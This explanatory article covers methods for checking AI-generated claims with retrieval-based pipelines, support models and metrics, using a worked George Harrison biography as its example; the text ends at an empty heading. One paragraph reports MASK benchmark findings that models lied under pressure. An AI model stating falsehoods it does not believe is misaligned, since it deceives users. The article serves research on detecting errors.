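# Checking AI-generated claims with external verifiers and retrieval: methods, dependencies and failures

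## What does it mean to check a generated claim from outside the model?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text in which false statements look much like true ones. An external verifier is a system that checks this text from outside the model that wrote it. It compares a statement with a document, web search results or another model's judgement, then labels the statement as supported or unsupported. People use external verifiers either to find errors in a model's answers or to produce labels for training or scoring a different error detector. In the second role, the verifier is called a grader. The detector being tested is often an introspective method, which judges a statement using the generating model's own probabilities, repeated answers, stated confidence or internal activations.

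Suppose that someone asks a model for a short biography of George Harrison and gets this:

> George Harrison was the lead guitarist of the Beatles. His first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1970. He was drinking tea when the first copy reached his house.

A verifier with access to Wikipedia would label the first sentence supported, because the top of Harrison's article confirms it. The article dates the album to November 1968, so the verifier would label the date contradicted. It would probably find nothing about the tea, in Wikipedia or anywhere else, so the right label is "not enough information". This label doesn't mean the claim is false, and Harrison may well have been drinking tea.

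Real generated biographies contain the same mixture. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid people to check biographies by three commercial systems against Wikipedia. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, dated the fighter Glover Teixeira's American citizenship to November 2023 instead of November 2020. It also credited the actor Kang Ji-hwan with donations to charity that his Wikipedia page does not mention. The checkers had only one label for both errors, "not supported". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) separates automatic verifiers that offer only true and false from those that also allow "not enough information".

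### Claims, evidence and support

A claim is a statement in a model's output that can be true or false, and an atomic claim states a single fact. The second sentence about Harrison contains at least two atomic claims, that *Wonderwall Music* was his first solo album (true) and that it came out in November 1970 (false). Any single verdict on the sentence would therefore be wrong about part of it. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied, the average sentence contained 4.4 atomic claims, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

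A claim also has to make sense on its own. A verifier can't look up "He was drinking tea" until someone replaces "he" with a name. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) ask for a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once told when it was spoken. "George Harrison was 25 years old" fails this test because it leaves out when he was 25.

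Evidence is the text that a verifier consults about a claim. It supports the claim when, taken as true, it establishes that claim. Rashkin and colleagues test for support by asking whether an ordinary reader would agree, at some chosen level of confidence, that the claim holds "according to" the passage. For example, a passage that gives Harrison's birth date (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports the claim that he was 25 when the album appeared, because a reader can calculate his age from the dates even though the passage never mentions it.

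How much other knowledge the reader may add is partly a matter of convention. Rashkin and colleagues discuss a passage that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that those three films make up the trilogy. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) set a stricter rule for the people who labelled claims for its dataset. A sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer did not refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships, so the correct label was "not enough information".

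The word "hallucination" is less settled. Here it means a claim that a model states as fact but that is false or has no basis. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for plausible falsehoods, and mentions a common alternative, output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. Nobody can tell whether the sentence about the tea is a hallucination if only falsehoods count, but it very probably is one if baseless claims count too. Yang and colleagues call this type "factual fabrication".

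### Truth, support and belief

Checking a claim can mean asking whether it is true, whether a particular document supports it, or whether the model that wrote it believes it, and these questions can have different answers.

A true claim may lack support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The answer is true of the real world, but the passage does not support it. A source can also support a false claim. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article that listed one award for a director's debut film in a table but credited him with "various" awards in the text. The table was right, so a verifier that retrieved only the text would have accepted the error.

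An external verifier directly measures a source's support for a claim. Its verdict is informative about truth only to the extent that the source is reliable and the verifier interprets it correctly. Rashkin and colleagues explicitly exclude judgements of truth from their framework and leave the quality of the source to a separate assessment. Min and colleagues likewise define their score relative to a source that users trust, and they assume that the source does not contradict itself.

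An external verifier would flag a lie and an honest mistake alike, because telling them apart requires knowing what the model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. They asked a model each question once under pressure to state a falsehood, and then three more times neutrally. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the neutral answers, and a neutral answer as inaccurate if it contradicted the facts. None of the models whose results they charted was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, although the more capable ones answered over 70% of the neutral questions correctly. However, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers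 sometimes have no insight into what a model assesses to be true, if anything, and that honesty then has no workable definition.

### Kinds of external verifier

*Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) represents external checking as a function *p* = *D*(*y*, *E*), where *y* is the claim, *E* the evidence and *p* the estimated probability that the claim is false. The formula doesn't include who wrote the claim, so a verifier of this kind works equally well on a journalist's sentence and needs no access to the model that produced the text. External verifiers differ mainly in where they get the evidence.

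In the simplest case, someone supplies the evidence. The support model, the component that takes a claim with its evidence and outputs a verdict, receives a document along with the claim. This works for summaries, where the obvious evidence is the article being summarized. It doesn't help with the Harrison biography, which comes with no document.

Retrieval fills that gap by finding passages that bear on the claim, and it can search a fixed collection such as a saved copy of Wikipedia. The standard pattern comes from FEVER, whose baseline system retrieved documents, selected sentences from them and judged the claim against those sentences. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes the same three steps in most later work. To build the FEVER dataset, Thorne and colleagues had people write short claims from Wikipedia sentences and then alter them, for example by negating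 them or swapping one person for another. Annotators who did not know the original sentence labelled the resulting 185,445 claims as supported, refuted or not enough information, and recorded the evidence sentences for each supported or refuted claim.

The baseline did poorly. It chose the right label for 50.91% of test claims, compared with about 33% for random guessing, and gave both the right label and the right evidence for only 31.87%. Selecting the evidence sentences was the hardest step.

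FEVER's claims were single sentences written by people. Around 2022 and 2023, researchers applied the pattern to model output, at first to short passages. Min and colleagues contrast the generated biographies they checked, which ran 110 to 151 words, with the 18 to 29 words of text in a 2022 predecessor. For longer text, researchers added a first step, splitting the output into atomic claims, which FActScore made standard.

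A checker can search the live web instead of the fixed collection, as the later system SAFE does with Google Search. The web covers recent events and obscure people that a saved collection misses, but it changes from day to day and includes pages that no one has vetted.

The last kind of external verifier is a second language model that labels a claim "true" or "false" using only what it learned in training, without consulting documents. This is cheap to run, but in 2023 it was not very accurate. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge InstructGPT's biographies this way, it estimated that 82.1% of the claims were supported, while human checkers found 42.5%. With Wikipedia passages in the prompt, ChatGPT's estimate fell to 47.6%. Newer models have learned more facts, but as Yang and colleagues point out, a language model used as a verifier can also hallucinate. The verifier must also be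 a different model from the one that made the claim, because having a model grade its own answer is an introspective method.

### Introspective methods

Introspective methods add something to the formula that external verifiers do without: signals from the generating model. There are four main types.

Token probability methods use the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it generated the text, and treat a low probability as a warning. Klassert (2026) notes in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* that averaging these probabilities over a long answer can hide the one token that matters.

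Sampling consistency methods sample several answers to the same question and treat disagreement between them as a sign of error. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Such methods catch this kind of guessing.

Stated confidence is the figure a model gives when asked how sure it is. Obtaining it requires no special access, but models tend to overstate their confidence, and the figure changes with the wording of the request.

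A probe is a small classifier that reads a property such as factual error from the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes text. It takes access to the model's internals and, usually, a stock of labelled examples to learn from. (Klassert reserves the word "introspective" for methods that read internal states, a narrower use than the one here.)

All four can miss an error when the model shows no sign of uncertainty. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) describes two versions of Llama3-8B that made the same mistake on a multiple-choice question about a pregnant patient. When the researchers shuffled the options, one version changed its answer, but the other kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. Repeated questioning would catch only the first version's error. Across their benchmarks, the detectors mostly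 tracked consistency rather than correctness, and the researchers recommend checking against external knowledge for errors that persist.

Confident errors do not seem to be rare. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documented them in models that demonstrably had the right answer available, and *HACK* (2025) put their share of such hallucinations at between 9% and 43%, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. External verifiers avoid this problem, but their performance depends heavily on the quality of retrieval, as *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) observes.

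### Precision, recall, base rate and AUC

The same few measures apply to both families, and counts from one study illustrate them. Su and colleagues gave a judge model the correct answers and reference evidence for a set of questions, and had it label other models' answers. Four students then reviewed its verdicts on 1,602 answers. They agreed with 97.42% of the 890 "hallucination" verdicts and 99.02% of the 712 other verdicts, which gives the following counts.

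| | Judge: false | Judge: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: false | 867 | 7 | 874 |
| Students: correct | 23 | 705 | 728 |
| Total | 890 | 712 | 1,602 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are false, here 867 out of 890, or 97%. Recall is the share of false answers that the judge flagged, here 867 out of 874, or 99%. The base rate is the share of all answers that are false, here 874 out of 1,602, or 55%. The judge graded the answers using an answer key, so precision and recall would probably be lower for a verifier that must find its own evidence.

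Precision depends on the base rate of false answers as well as on the detector. Suppose that only 5% of the 1,602 answers, about 80, had been false. With the same error rates, the judge would catch 79 of them and wrongly flag about 48 of the 1,522 correct ones. Its precision would drop to 62%, so more than a third of its flags would be false alarms.

Many detectors give a score instead of a verdict, so their precision and recall depend on the threshold the user sets. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a random false claim a higher suspicion score than a random true one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two false claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true claims score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the false claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

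Su and colleagues prefer AUC partly because it copes with datasets in which one class is much larger than the other, but the same property can mislead users. The judge in the table has an AUC of 0.98 if ties count as half, and it would have the same AUC at a base rate of 5%, where its precision is 62%. Users can infer little from a high benchmark AUC about how many false alarms they will see unless they also know roughly how often the model is wrong.

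The share of generated claims that an external source supports varies widely, even within one model. Min and colleagues found support in Wikipedia for 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies overall, but the share fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. They call this share "factual precision", which is a property of the text rather than of the detector.

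## How does a retrieval-based checking pipeline work, step by step?

A retrieval-based checker processes a long answer in stages. It extracts the claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own, drops those that nobody could check, writes search queries, retrieves evidence, judges each claim against that evidence, and combines the verdicts into a score. A language model does most of the work, with a different prompt at each stage. Suppose the input is this longer version of the Harrison biography:

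> George Harrison was the lead guitarist of the Beatles. He wrote "Something" and "Here Comes the Sun", which both appeared on *Abbey Road*. His first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1970. He was drinking tea when the first copy reached his house. It is still the loveliest record any Beatle made alone.

The biography and the outputs shown for it are illustrations, but the stages come from five published systems: FActScore and FacTool from 2023, and SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE from 2024. Their original language models are long out of date, but researchers still use most of the designs, usually with newer models.

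### Extracting claims

FActScore splits an answer into sentences and prompts a language model to break each sentence into short statements that each contain one fact. The first column below shows what a model might produce from the biography, and the other two show the next two stages.

| Extracted claim | Self-contained version | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|
| George Harrison was the lead guitarist of the Beatles. | (unchanged) | Yes |
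| He wrote "Something". | George Harrison wrote the song "Something". | Yes |
| He wrote "Here Comes the Sun". | George Harrison wrote the song "Here Comes the Sun". | Yes |
| "Something" appeared on *Abbey Road*. | The song "Something" appeared on the Beatles album *Abbey Road*. | Yes |
| "Here Comes the Sun" appeared on *Abbey Road*. | The song "Here Comes the Sun" appeared on the Beatles album *Abbey Road*. | Yes |
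| *Wonderwall Music* was his first solo album. | *Wonderwall Music* was George Harrison's first solo album. | Yes |
| It came out in November 1970. | *Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1970. | Yes |
| He was drinking tea when the first copy reached his house. | George Harrison was drinking tea when the first copy of *Wonderwall Music* reached his house. | Yes |
| It is the loveliest record any Beatle made alone. | *Wonderwall Music* is the loveliest record any Beatle made alone. | No (opinion) |

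FActScore skips the rewriting. It checks every claim in a biography against the Wikipedia article about that person, so it is usually obvious who "he" refers to.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from Wei and colleagues' *Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024), searches the web, so it has to resolve the pronouns. It extracts claims with FActScore's prompt, almost unchanged, and then prompts a model to replace the vague references in each claim. Another call checks whether the claim is relevant to the user's question, and SAFE discards it if not. But a relevant claim may not be checkable. The remark about the loveliest record is relevant to a question about Harrison, so SAFE might well keep it, search for it and count it as unsupported. The relevance check can also discard good claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer ran it on 211 claims in *VERISCORE* (2024). It removed 11%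 of them, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

VeriScore, built by Song and colleagues, does all three jobs in one step. It prompts a model to extract only verifiable claims, meaning those that describe a single event or state, with any details of time and place needed to identify it. Opinions, advice and fiction produce no claims. The model extracts claims from one marked sentence at a time, but the prompt also includes the user's question, up to three sentences before the marked one and up to one after, so the model can replace "he" with "George Harrison" as it extracts. The filter removes little from biographies, which yielded about two claims per sentence, and far more from short stories, which yielded about three per hundred sentences.

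Three annotators preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements. But the test was somewhat unfair to SAFE, because Song and colleagues left out its relevance check to save time and money, then asked the annotators to favour the list with the least uncheckable content.

VeriScore's claims are also bigger. It treats "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as one claim with three parts, whereas FActScore aims for one fact per claim. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran SAFE and VeriScore on the same answers with the same model and got an average of 94 claims per answer from SAFE and 34 from VeriScore. The two systems therefore differ in what their scores count, even before either looks for evidence.

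### Finding evidence and judging claims

FActScore takes its evidence from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 April 2023, so it needs no search engine. The copy is cut into passages of up to 256 tokens, and for each claim a retrieval model picks the five most relevant passages from the subject's own article. This excludes passages about other people, but also other articles that could settle the claim. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim in a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's article confirms this but Flaherty's doesn't, so FActScore marks the true claim as unsupported.

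SAFE writes a Google query for each claim, retrieves the results, and writes another query, repeating this for a fixed number of rounds (five by default). Each query can follow up on what the last one found, but Zhao and colleagues saw many duplicate results. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the Google query and keeps the title, snippet and link of up to ten results.

For three of the Harrison claims, the search and judging stages might look like this:

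| Claim | Query | What comes back | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wonderwall Music* was George Harrison's first solo album. | George Harrison first solo album | An article calling *Wonderwall Music* his debut solo album | Supported |
| *Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1970. | *Wonderwall Music* release date | An article dating the album to November 1968 | Contradicted |
| George Harrison was drinking tea when the first copy of *Wonderwall Music* reached his house. | George Harrison tea first copy *Wonderwall Music* | Pages about Harrison and the album, none mentioning the tea | Not enough information |

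The other five checkable claims are true and easy to confirm, so the biography ends up with six supported claims and two others.

The judge in FActScore is a language model whose prompt contains the retrieved passages, the claim and the words "True or False?". If the model exposes its token probabilities, FActScore compares the probability of "True" with that of "False"; otherwise it uses the model's written answer. Other systems use a smaller model trained for this step. Some versions of FActScore add a second test, in which another model hides each token of the claim in turn and estimates how likely that token is, given text in the collection. A claim must pass both tests. The second test can catch errors made when the judge relies on its own assumptions. For example, Min and colleagues describe a judge that accepted "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian", apparently because of the name, although a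 passage described him as a Canadian architect; the second test rejected the claim.

VeriScore's judging rule is more explicit. A claim is supported if the search results back every part of it and contradict none. It is contradicted if some result conflicts with a part that no other result backs. It is inconclusive if no result addresses some part, or if the results conflict about it. Human annotators applied this rule to 320 claims and found 176 supported, 135 inconclusive and only 9 contradicted. Song and colleagues therefore merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" label. This simplifies scoring, but it no longer separates false claims, such as Harrison's wrong release date, from claims that can't be traced, such as his cup of tea.

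In *VERIFASTSCORE*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) count about 60 calls for VeriScore to check a typical answer of 14 sentences: 14 to extract 23 claims, 23 to search for evidence and 23 to judge the claims. Their own system uses whole sentences as search queries, then one trained model extracts and judges all the claims in a single pass.

### FActScore's formula

For a single answer *y*, FActScore computes

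*f*(*y*) = (supported claims in *y*) / (all claims in *y*)

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answered. The automatic version has no stage that drops opinions, so it would probably give the Harrison biography 6/9, or 0.67. Without the remark about the loveliest record, the same biography would get 6/8, or 0.75.

FActScore averages over answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. If a model writes the biography that scores 0.75 and a two-claim answer with one supported claim, which scores 0.5, its FActScore is 0.625, although 7 of its 10 claims are supported. Within an answer, every claim has equal weight, so the title of the album on which "Something" appeared counts as much as whether Harrison was a Beatle.

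The score also depends on whether irrelevant claims are counted in the denominator. Min and colleagues' human annotators could label a claim "irrelevant", a label that covered claims depending on an earlier, unsupported one. One generated sentence, which listed television programmes in which the performer Ylona Garcia had appeared, contained eight claims: four supported, two unsupported and two irrelevant. The claim that she had appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* was unsupported, so the annotators labelled the claim that it is a TV show irrelevant. The sentence scores 4/8 if irrelevant claims are counted and 4/6 if they aren't. The published scores include them, since ChatGPT's 58.3% matches the published label counts only on that basis. Excluding them would raise its score to about 65%.

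The formula excludes refusals and favors short answers. ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies, which did not lower its score. A model that wrote only "George Harrison was the lead guitarist of the Beatles" would get a perfect score of 1. Min and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

### F1@K

SAFE puts length into the score itself. Let *S* be the number of supported claims in an answer, *N* the number of unsupported ones, and *K* the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. Claims that SAFE has discarded as irrelevant do not count. Then

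- precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*)
- recall = min(*S* / *K*, 1)
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0 if *S* = 0

The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low. The Harrison biography has *S* = 6 and *N* = 2. If *K* = 12, its precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and its recall is 6/12 = 0.5, so its F1@K is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. The one-sentence biography has perfect precision but a recall of 1/12, so its F1@K is 0.15.

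Each supported claim raises recall until the answer contains *K* of them, after which recall stays at 1. Because this recall depends only on the number of supported claims, it doesn't measure whether the answer contains the facts that matter. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Adding supported trivia about Mary would raise its recall just as much as adding the missing explanation.

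Whoever runs the evaluation chooses *K*, and this choice can affect the score more than the verdicts do. For each kind of task, Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims that VeriScore extracted per answer across all the tested models, which was 26 for biographies and 4 for a set of questions with short answers. The Harrison biography, with six supported and two unsupported claims, would score 0.35 at *K* = 26 and 0.86 at *K* = 4. The median also depends on which models are compared. If a researcher adds several wordy ones, *K* rises and the other models' scores can fall, even though their answers haven't changed.

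Song and colleagues' results show this effect. On the short questions, Claude 3 Haiku outscored GPT-4o, even though a slightly smaller share of Haiku's claims had support (72.7% against 74.7%). Haiku made an average of 5.5 claims per answer, above the *K* of 4, while GPT-4o's briefer answers averaged 3.4. GPT-4o's lower score seems hard to justify for questions that need only a short answer.

Later papers define *K* and recall in other ways. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets *K* to the median number of supported claims, which is lower than the median number of all claims unless every claim is supported. Wang and colleagues use the average number of claims that human annotators found. For their own system, which judges sentences, they use the average number of checkable sentences. Rajendhran and colleagues define recall as the number of all claims, supported or not, divided by *K*. That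 would give the Harrison biography a recall of 8/12 and a score of 0.71 instead of 0.6.

### Tools other than search

A search engine is little use for checking whether a program works, so *FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) keeps the general pipeline but adapts the definition of a claim and the tool that supplies the evidence to the type of output.

| Output | What counts as a claim | What FacTool sends to a tool | Evidence |
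|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a factual question | A statement of up to 15 words | Two Google queries | Search results |
| Program | A block of code | Three test inputs and three alternative solutions | The output that most solutions give for each input |
| Worked maths problem | One calculation, such as 30/3 = 10 | A line of Python that repeats the calculation | True or false |
| Literature review | A paper's title, year and authors | The title, as a Google Scholar query | The paper's details on Google Scholar |

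These verdicts sometimes cover less than they appear to. Python can confirm that 30/3 is 10, but not that the problem called for dividing 30 by 3. Google Scholar can confirm that a paper exists and that the review gives the right authors and year, but Chern and colleagues put off the question of whether it was the right paper to cite.

FacTool's method for checking code is hardly external. ChatGPT or GPT-4 writes alternative solutions, Python runs them, and FacTool treats the majority output as correct. If the same model wrote the program under test, this is in effect a sampling consistency check that uses Python to compare the samples, so a mistake the model makes every time would pass.

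### Deciding when to stop searching

SAFE spends five searches on whether Harrison was in the Beatles, which any recent language model could answer without looking it up. Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, let the model decide how much to search. FIRE doesn't extract claims; it takes atomic claims as its input and handles each one in a loop:

1. The model receives the claim and the evidence so far, which at first is none.
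2. If it is confident, it answers "true" or "false" and the loop ends.
3. If not, it writes a search query, and FIRE adds the results to the evidence.
4. After a set number of searches, the model has to give a verdict on whatever evidence it has.

For the Harrison biography, the model would probably accept the claim about the Beatles without searching, search for the album's release date, and search more than once to check the claim about the tea. When models search repeatedly, they tend to write nearly the same query each time, even when told to look for something new. FIRE therefore also stops when two consecutive queries or sets of results are very similar.

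Checking 559 claims with the small model GPT-4o-mini cost $2.93 for searches and $0.43 for the model using SAFE, compared with $0.20 and $0.14 using FIRE. The two systems were about equally accurate overall, and each did better on some datasets. Requiring at least one search per claim nearly doubled the search cost without improving the verdicts.

FIRE saves money by relying on the model's memory. When the model answers before any search, it works like a verifier without retrieval, and nothing in the loop will correct a confident error. The paper's tests could not show much of this risk, because two of the three datasets contained mostly common knowledge. When Xie and colleagues switched off searching, GPT-4o became slightly better at spotting false claims on those two datasets and clearly worse on the third, which had more obscure facts. Of the 135 errors they examined by hand, they attributed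 16 to incorrect knowledge in the model and 30 to missing or inaccurate evidence.

FIRE also has no label for "not enough information", so it must call the claim about the tea either true or false. The paper's results provide little evidence of how well FIRE handles such claims. For two of its four datasets, Xie and colleagues removed the claims that annotators had marked "not supported", keeping only those with clearer evidence for or against.

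### The same designs in 2026

Papers from 2026 use FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE as baselines or as measures of success. FacTool seems to have dropped out of use as a baseline. Wang and colleagues list it among earlier work but don't run it.

The most common change is a newer language model. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) runs FActScore and SAFE on GPT-5.4, and *Only Say What You Know* runs VeriScore on GPT-5. Wang and colleagues tried VeriScore with five models but SAFE only with GPT-4o-mini, because of its cost. They may also have used a reduced version of SAFE, since their figures show one search per claim instead of the default five.

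Other papers mix parts from different systems. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) keeps FActScore's three steps and its 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but extracts claims with VeriScore's prompt. FActScore's prompt, written for biographies, often produced uncheckable claims from general chatbot answers.

FIRE has changed the most, partly because it is only one part of a pipeline. *DeepFact* (2026), a study of research reports, runs a GPT-4.1 claim extractor before FIRE, adds a "not enough evidence" label, and combines the claim verdicts into sentence verdicts, counting a sentence as supported only if all its claims are. By that rule, two of the four sentences in the Harrison biography are supported, although six of its eight claims are. *Stop or Clarify?* (2026) replaces FIRE's web search with a fixed collection shared by every method in the comparison, and notes that the methods' originally published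 scores are not comparable with its own. *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026) stays closer to the original, with at most five rounds and then a forced verdict.

Newer tests only partly support FIRE's central idea, that a model should choose when to search again. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compares a single round of retrieval with a FIRE-style checker that can run a second. With the second round, accuracy rose from 38.1% to 47.6% on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, but fell from 60.0% to 56.4% on ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims. The samples had only 63 and 55 claims, so the differences amount to six claims and two claims. The second round also fetched more passages than the single round did, which alone could explain the gain. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites another study of search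 agents, in which accuracy rose up to about three searches and then levelled off.

Replacing the language model can change a system's behaviour as much as redesigning it, and a newer model doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues measured the share of checkable sentences in their three benchmarks that received any verdict from VeriScore. It averaged 74% with GPT-4o-mini and 86% with Qwen3-235B, but only 56% with GPT-5.1.

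## How does a separate model decide whether the evidence supports a claim?

Once a pipeline has a self-contained claim and some evidence, it passes both to the support model. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, write this step as a function

*M*(*D*, *c*) ∈ {0, 1}

where *D* is a document, *c* is a claim, and the output is 1 if the document supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Most support models actually compute a score, usually between 0 and 1, and accept the claim if the score is above a threshold such as 0.5. Like VeriScore's "unsupported" label, an output of 0 covers both contradicted claims and claims that the document never mentions.

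If there are several documents, Tang and colleagues apply the function to each one and accept the claim if any single document supports it. This fails when the evidence is split across documents. Suppose one page gives Harrison's date of birth and another gives the release date of *Wonderwall Music*. Neither page alone establishes that he was 25 when the album came out, so the rule rejects a claim that the two pages support together. Joining the pages into one input solves this, but support models tend to do worse on longer inputs.

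### Entailment classifiers

The separate model can be an entailment classifier, a tool researchers had before chatbots existed. It reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. If the premise is the evidence and the hypothesis is the claim, these labels correspond to supported, contradicted and not enough information.

These classifiers are small and fast, but many can read only about 512 tokens at once. *Grounded in Context* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software company Deepchecks works within this limit. Its system splits an answer into claims of up to 60 tokens, drops greetings and titles, and splits the source documents into chunks. For each claim, it picks the most relevant chunks that fit, scores the claim against each one, and combines the scores, giving extra weight to negative results.

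The company tested the system on RAGTruth, a set of model responses based on supplied documents, in which people had marked the unsupported parts. A version built from public components reached an F1 of 0.72 in identifying responses with unsupported content, and the company's current version reached 0.83. It was least precise on text written from structured data, which is hard to split into meaningful chunks.

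Entailment classifiers also learn from examples simpler than the sentences chatbots write. Tang and colleagues discuss a summary of a television interview. A sentence in the summary stated that some airlines consider weather and labour problems outside their control, but that experts disagree. In the transcript, the expert accepted the weather excuse and rejected only the labour one. One of the sentence's four facts was therefore unsupported, and finding it required combining remarks from different parts of the conversation.

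### Small models trained for fact-checking

Tang and colleagues built MiniCheck to handle such sentences. There were too few human-labelled errors to train on, so they used two methods to create examples with the help of GPT-4.

The first method starts from a claim, which a model splits into atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when taken together. For the claim about Harrison's age, these could be "Harrison was born in February 1943" and "*Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1968". GPT-4 then writes a document containing all the sentences, which becomes a supported example. For an unsupported example, it rewrites the document without one of the sentences, and a further check confirms that the remaining text doesn't establish the fact. The two documents are nearly identical but have opposite labels, so a model can't learn to classify them by topic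 or vocabulary.

The second method starts from a real document, so that the training text looks less artificial. GPT-4 summarizes each third of the document in one sentence, which becomes a claim. The researchers then delete sentences from the source one at a time and check which facts still have support. They also test each claim against the other two thirds, which may repeat the same information in other words.

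The two methods produced 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 difficult ones from an existing entailment dataset and trained several small models. The best, MiniCheck-FT5, has 770 million parameters. They tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they assembled from ten datasets in which people had labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. Most of the claims come from models' summaries of news and meetings and from their answers to questions. The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected, so guessing scores 50%.

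| Model | Type | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed (11 billion parameters) | Entailment classifier | 61.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | General model with a prompt | 69.6% |
| AlignScore (355 million parameters) | Trained on several related tasks | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 (770 million parameters) | Trained for fact-checking | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | General model with a prompt | 75.3% |

MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4 at judging whether evidence supports a claim, for less than 1/400 of the cost. It checked whole sentences, and splitting them into atomic facts first lowered its score by 1.4 points. It was trained only on English data and doesn't explain its decisions.

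Later models kept the approach and changed the training data. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the top model in 2024 was Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which learned from text generated by the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. *InFi-Check* (2026) trains a model to detect errors and identify their type. For each document, its pipeline generates one accurate claim and nine altered versions, each with a different kind of error.

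### Large models with a prompt, and decision models

The simplest method is to prompt a general language model to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, as in FActScore. The wording of the prompt affects how strict the model is. For example, SAFE's prompt tells the model to accept a claim that the evidence strongly implies, while other prompts tell it to reject a claim if any detail is missing from the evidence.

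In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which choose from a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each instead of writing text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that such models held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in November 2026, led by nimble-v4-max with 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson's own product, which combines the verdicts of three models, scored about the same.

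The leaderboard now includes an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth. On the original ten, nimble-v4-max averages about 78%, three points above GPT-4's score in 2024, which is a small gain for two and a half years. On ExpertQA, one of the original ten, GPT-4 scored 59% and nimble-v4-max scored 60%.

Models with similar scores can also make very different errors. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five decision models with the general model GPT-6 Sol on 2,675 responses from RAGTruth. Perplexity's decision model and GPT-6 Sol both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%. Perplexity's model missed 31.5% of the responses with unsupported content and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the others. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%.

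If only 5% of responses contained an error, about half of the flags from Perplexity's decision model would be correct, compared with about 15% of those from GPT-6 Sol. An editor with little time would probably prefer Perplexity's model, and someone checking drug doses would probably prefer GPT-6 Sol. Checking the whole set cost $0.09 with Perplexity's model and $10.97 with GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which Liu and colleagues also used as a decision model, did not do well, scoring 64%.

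### Wrong and ambiguous labels

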